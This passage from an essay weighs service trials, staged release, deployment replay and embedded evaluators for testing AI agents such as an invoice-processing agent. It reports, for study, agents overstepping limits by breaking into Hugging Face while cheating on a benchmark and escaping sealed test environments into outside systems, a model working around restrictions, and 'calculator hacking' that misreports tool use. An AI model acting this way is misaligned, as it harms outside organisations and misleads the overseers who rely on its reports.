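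Four weeks of trial would take more than half of that period, and preparation and analysis could easily take the rest. Five copies each working 40 hours a week accumulate 200 agent-hours, so an agent that needed 1,980 hours to pass would be on trial for ten weeks. By then, a rival would probably have released a more capable model.

For an invoice agent, this matters less than it seems. A firm's accounts department probably cares more about wrong payments than about a small difference on a general index. The trial also delays only one product, because the developer can sell the same model for other work in the meantime. If every developer of invoice agents had to run a trial, none would lose four weeks to a competitor.

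Delay can also harm customers. If a new agent makes half as many mistakes as the one firms already use, each week of testing keeps the worse agent in use for another week. This is a good reason to allow shorter trials for modest changes to an existing agent than for first releases.

### Harm to people outside the trial

An agent on trial can affect people who never agreed to take part. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* describes two cases from 2026. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity benchmark. Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had reached the internet from test environments that should have been sealed, and had entered outside organisations' real systems. METR studied the first case with another research group, Redwood Research, and then began investigating the second.

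California sued OpenAI in November 2026. The state's attorney general alleges that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

Both cases Tom's Guide describes began in cybersecurity tests, which ask agents to attack computers. An invoice trial doesn't ask for that, so the risk of a break-in should be lower. But the invoice agent starts with legitimate access to real mailboxes and accounts, and staff approval of payments wouldn't stop it from falsely accusing a supplier of fraud in a message. The developer could let it write only to known suppliers, limit how many messages it sends, and have staff approve any message that changes an order.

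Such restrictions make the trial safer, but also less realistic unless customers keep them. If the developer plans to lift the limit on messages at release, the trial won't show what the agent does without it.

Kapoor and colleagues took some care to avoid harming outsiders in their app trial. They stopped their two dry runs before submission to avoid adding to Apple's app review queue. They also told Apple's security team about their results four weeks before publishing them, because others could use the same method to flood the App Store with poor apps.

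### The case for staged release

A developer could skip the trial and offer the invoice agent to 50 firms for the first four weeks. Those firms would produce 8,000 agent-hours, ten times as many as the trial. The chance of seeing a fault that occurs once every 5,000 hours would rise from 15% to 80%. If one firm in ten uses a purchasing system that causes the agent to make mistakes, the chance that at least one of the 50 uses it would be 99.5%, compared with 41% for five firms. The customers would also be paying for the agent, so the hours might cost the developer almost nothing.

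The advantage of staged release grows with each stage. In another four weeks, 1,000 firms would produce 160,000 hours of use, and the same fault would appear about 32 times. Firms would also keep using the agent after the first month, so the developer would find out what happens to a memory file after half a year, which a four-week trial can't show.

Developers can start even earlier, with their own staff. OpenAI found through internal use that its long-running model tended to work around restrictions, which its usual tests had missed. Internal use costs little because employees are doing work they would do anyway. The disadvantage is that it mostly tests the work an AI company does, which includes a lot of programming and probably little invoice processing.

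A developer can also test a new model on conversations that users had with an earlier one. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes how the company takes a recent conversation, removes the old model's last reply and has the new model write another. Automatic graders then look for unwanted behaviour, such as deceiving the user about what a tool did. After building this system, OpenAI can reuse it for each new model.

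OpenAI analysed about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. Its estimates of how often each kind of misbehaviour would occur after release were typically wrong by a factor of 1.5. OpenAI says the method can't be expected to measure anything rarer than one message in 200,000. A trial of 5,000 invoices would be far less sensitive, because it could rule out only faults that occur in more than about one invoice in 1,700.

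The new models also seemed to have trouble telling replayed conversations from real ones. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of replayed conversations and 5.4% of real ones as tests, but it classified almost all the examples from traditional tests correctly. Replay may therefore avoid evaluation awareness better than a service trial with invented invoices would.

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, reports 13 cases in which a kind of misbehaviour became more or less common by a factor of at least 1.5 when a new model replaced an old one. Replay predicted the direction of change in 12 of them, while OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts predicted it in only seven. Across all 20 kinds of misbehaviour in GPT-5.4, however, replay did no better overall than assuming that nothing would change.

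The largest error concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a web browser to do arithmetic and presents this as a search. Replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies from GPT-5.4, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times the prediction. The researchers attribute most errors of this size to differences between the replay system and the real one, and they expect to be able to reduce those differences.

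OpenAI has tried the method on agents too. It used 120,000 records of its employees' work with coding agents to predict how a newer model would behave. Letting the new model act on live systems would have been dangerous, so another language model simulated the tools' responses. With enough background information, the simulation was so realistic that a model used to distinguish it from real use did little better than chance. This kind of replay gives the new model almost no opportunity to harm outsiders.

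For the invoice agent, though, replay has two gaps. The main study left out business customers, conversations with attached files, and software that other companies build on OpenAI's models, categories that together cover most invoice processing. The method also generates only the next reply to a history that the old model created, so it could show how the new agent reacts to a false note in its memory, but not how many false notes it would write over a month. A developer could replay a month of invoices in order and keep the agent's memory throughout, but a program would then also have to imitate the staff and suppliers.

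### Who takes the risk and who sees the records

Suppose the invoice agent has a serious fault once every 500 hours. In the service trial, all five copies stop after the first serious fault. In the staged release to 50 firms, the agent would have about 16 in four weeks if nobody intervened. The developer could stop the release sooner only if it heard about the faults. Customers who don't check every payment may not notice them, or may correct them without telling anyone.

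If firms reported one serious fault in ten, the developer would hear of an average of 1.6 from 8,000 hours of use, the same number it would expect from 800 hours with observers who saw everything. Underreporting was also a problem with the Eclipse 500 in service, since private owners didn't have to report failures. Automatic monitoring of agents would help, but a payment to the wrong supplier can look normal in a log.

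Early users of software usually face much less danger than passengers on new airliners did before 1947. A developer can also withdraw an agent from every customer within minutes, whereas an aircraft manufacturer may need months to modify a fleet. For an agent that only suggests expense codes, staged release is probably better value than a trial. The case for staged release is weaker for an agent that sends money, because withdrawing the agent doesn't bring back payments it has already made.

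A careful developer could make staged release much safer by having its first 50 customers approve every payment, recording every fault and letting an outside examiner read the records. This would be a service trial with 50 firms instead of five. The choice therefore depends less on the number of hours than on whether the first users know what they have agreed to, who checks the agent's work and who can stop it.

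Another problem is that outside evaluators generally can't see real conversations because they are private, as OpenAI acknowledges on its alignment blog. OpenAI tested whether outsiders could do without its data by replaying 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection. The estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. Outsiders could therefore roughly check a developer's claims, at least for chatbots. WildChat would be of little use for checking an invoice agent, because it doesn't contain company accounts.

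### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. They and other large developers also signed a voluntary agreement at the White House that commits them to using independent auditors.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests shortly before release come too late. Apollo, which studies whether models deceive their developers, points out that the Hugging Face attack happened much earlier in development. Some of the worst risks may arise while a company uses a model internally, and many depend on the company's controls as much as on the model. The objection about timing is also a sound one against relying on a service trial, which would begin only when an agent was almost ready for customers.

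In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that METR had started receiving access similar to an employee's and would publish its risk assessments. Six METR staff have company computers and office space, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto METR's findings, and METR may publicly question a redaction. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, has more limited access and needs approval to publish.

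Anthropic also chose Accenture, a consulting company with which it already runs a joint business group, and will pay the company directly for the work. Tom's Guide reports that a group of evaluators had argued against such commercial ties in an open letter.

OpenAI's programme began a month later. The company's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names four organisations. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says six Apollo staff will spend four months studying whether models try to undermine their developers' controls. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own tests for behaviour such as deception. METR will examine safeguards during a large training run, and Goodfire will analyse models as they train.

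Critics say this falls short of what OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objects that only two of the four organisations seem free to talk to employees. None can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI answers that no standards for such work exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Mowshowitz praises the choice of assessors but agrees the access doesn't match Altman's pledge.

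These arrangements suggest that a large developer could host a service trial's observers. If Apollo's six staff work full time, they will spend about 3,800 hours at OpenAI, more than three times the 1,100 person-hours assumed for the invoice trial. But they are there to look for deception and weak safeguards, and they could finish that work without learning how often an agent pays the wrong supplier.

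METR's access at Anthropic also excludes customer data, according to Reuters. There are good privacy reasons for this, but METR can't then use customers' records to check how well an agent does their ordinary work. In a service trial, the five firms could agree in advance to let an examiner see those records. The published terms for embedded evaluators deal mainly with access and publication, whereas the FAA can refuse to certify an aircraft if the test flights don't give it reasonable assurance.
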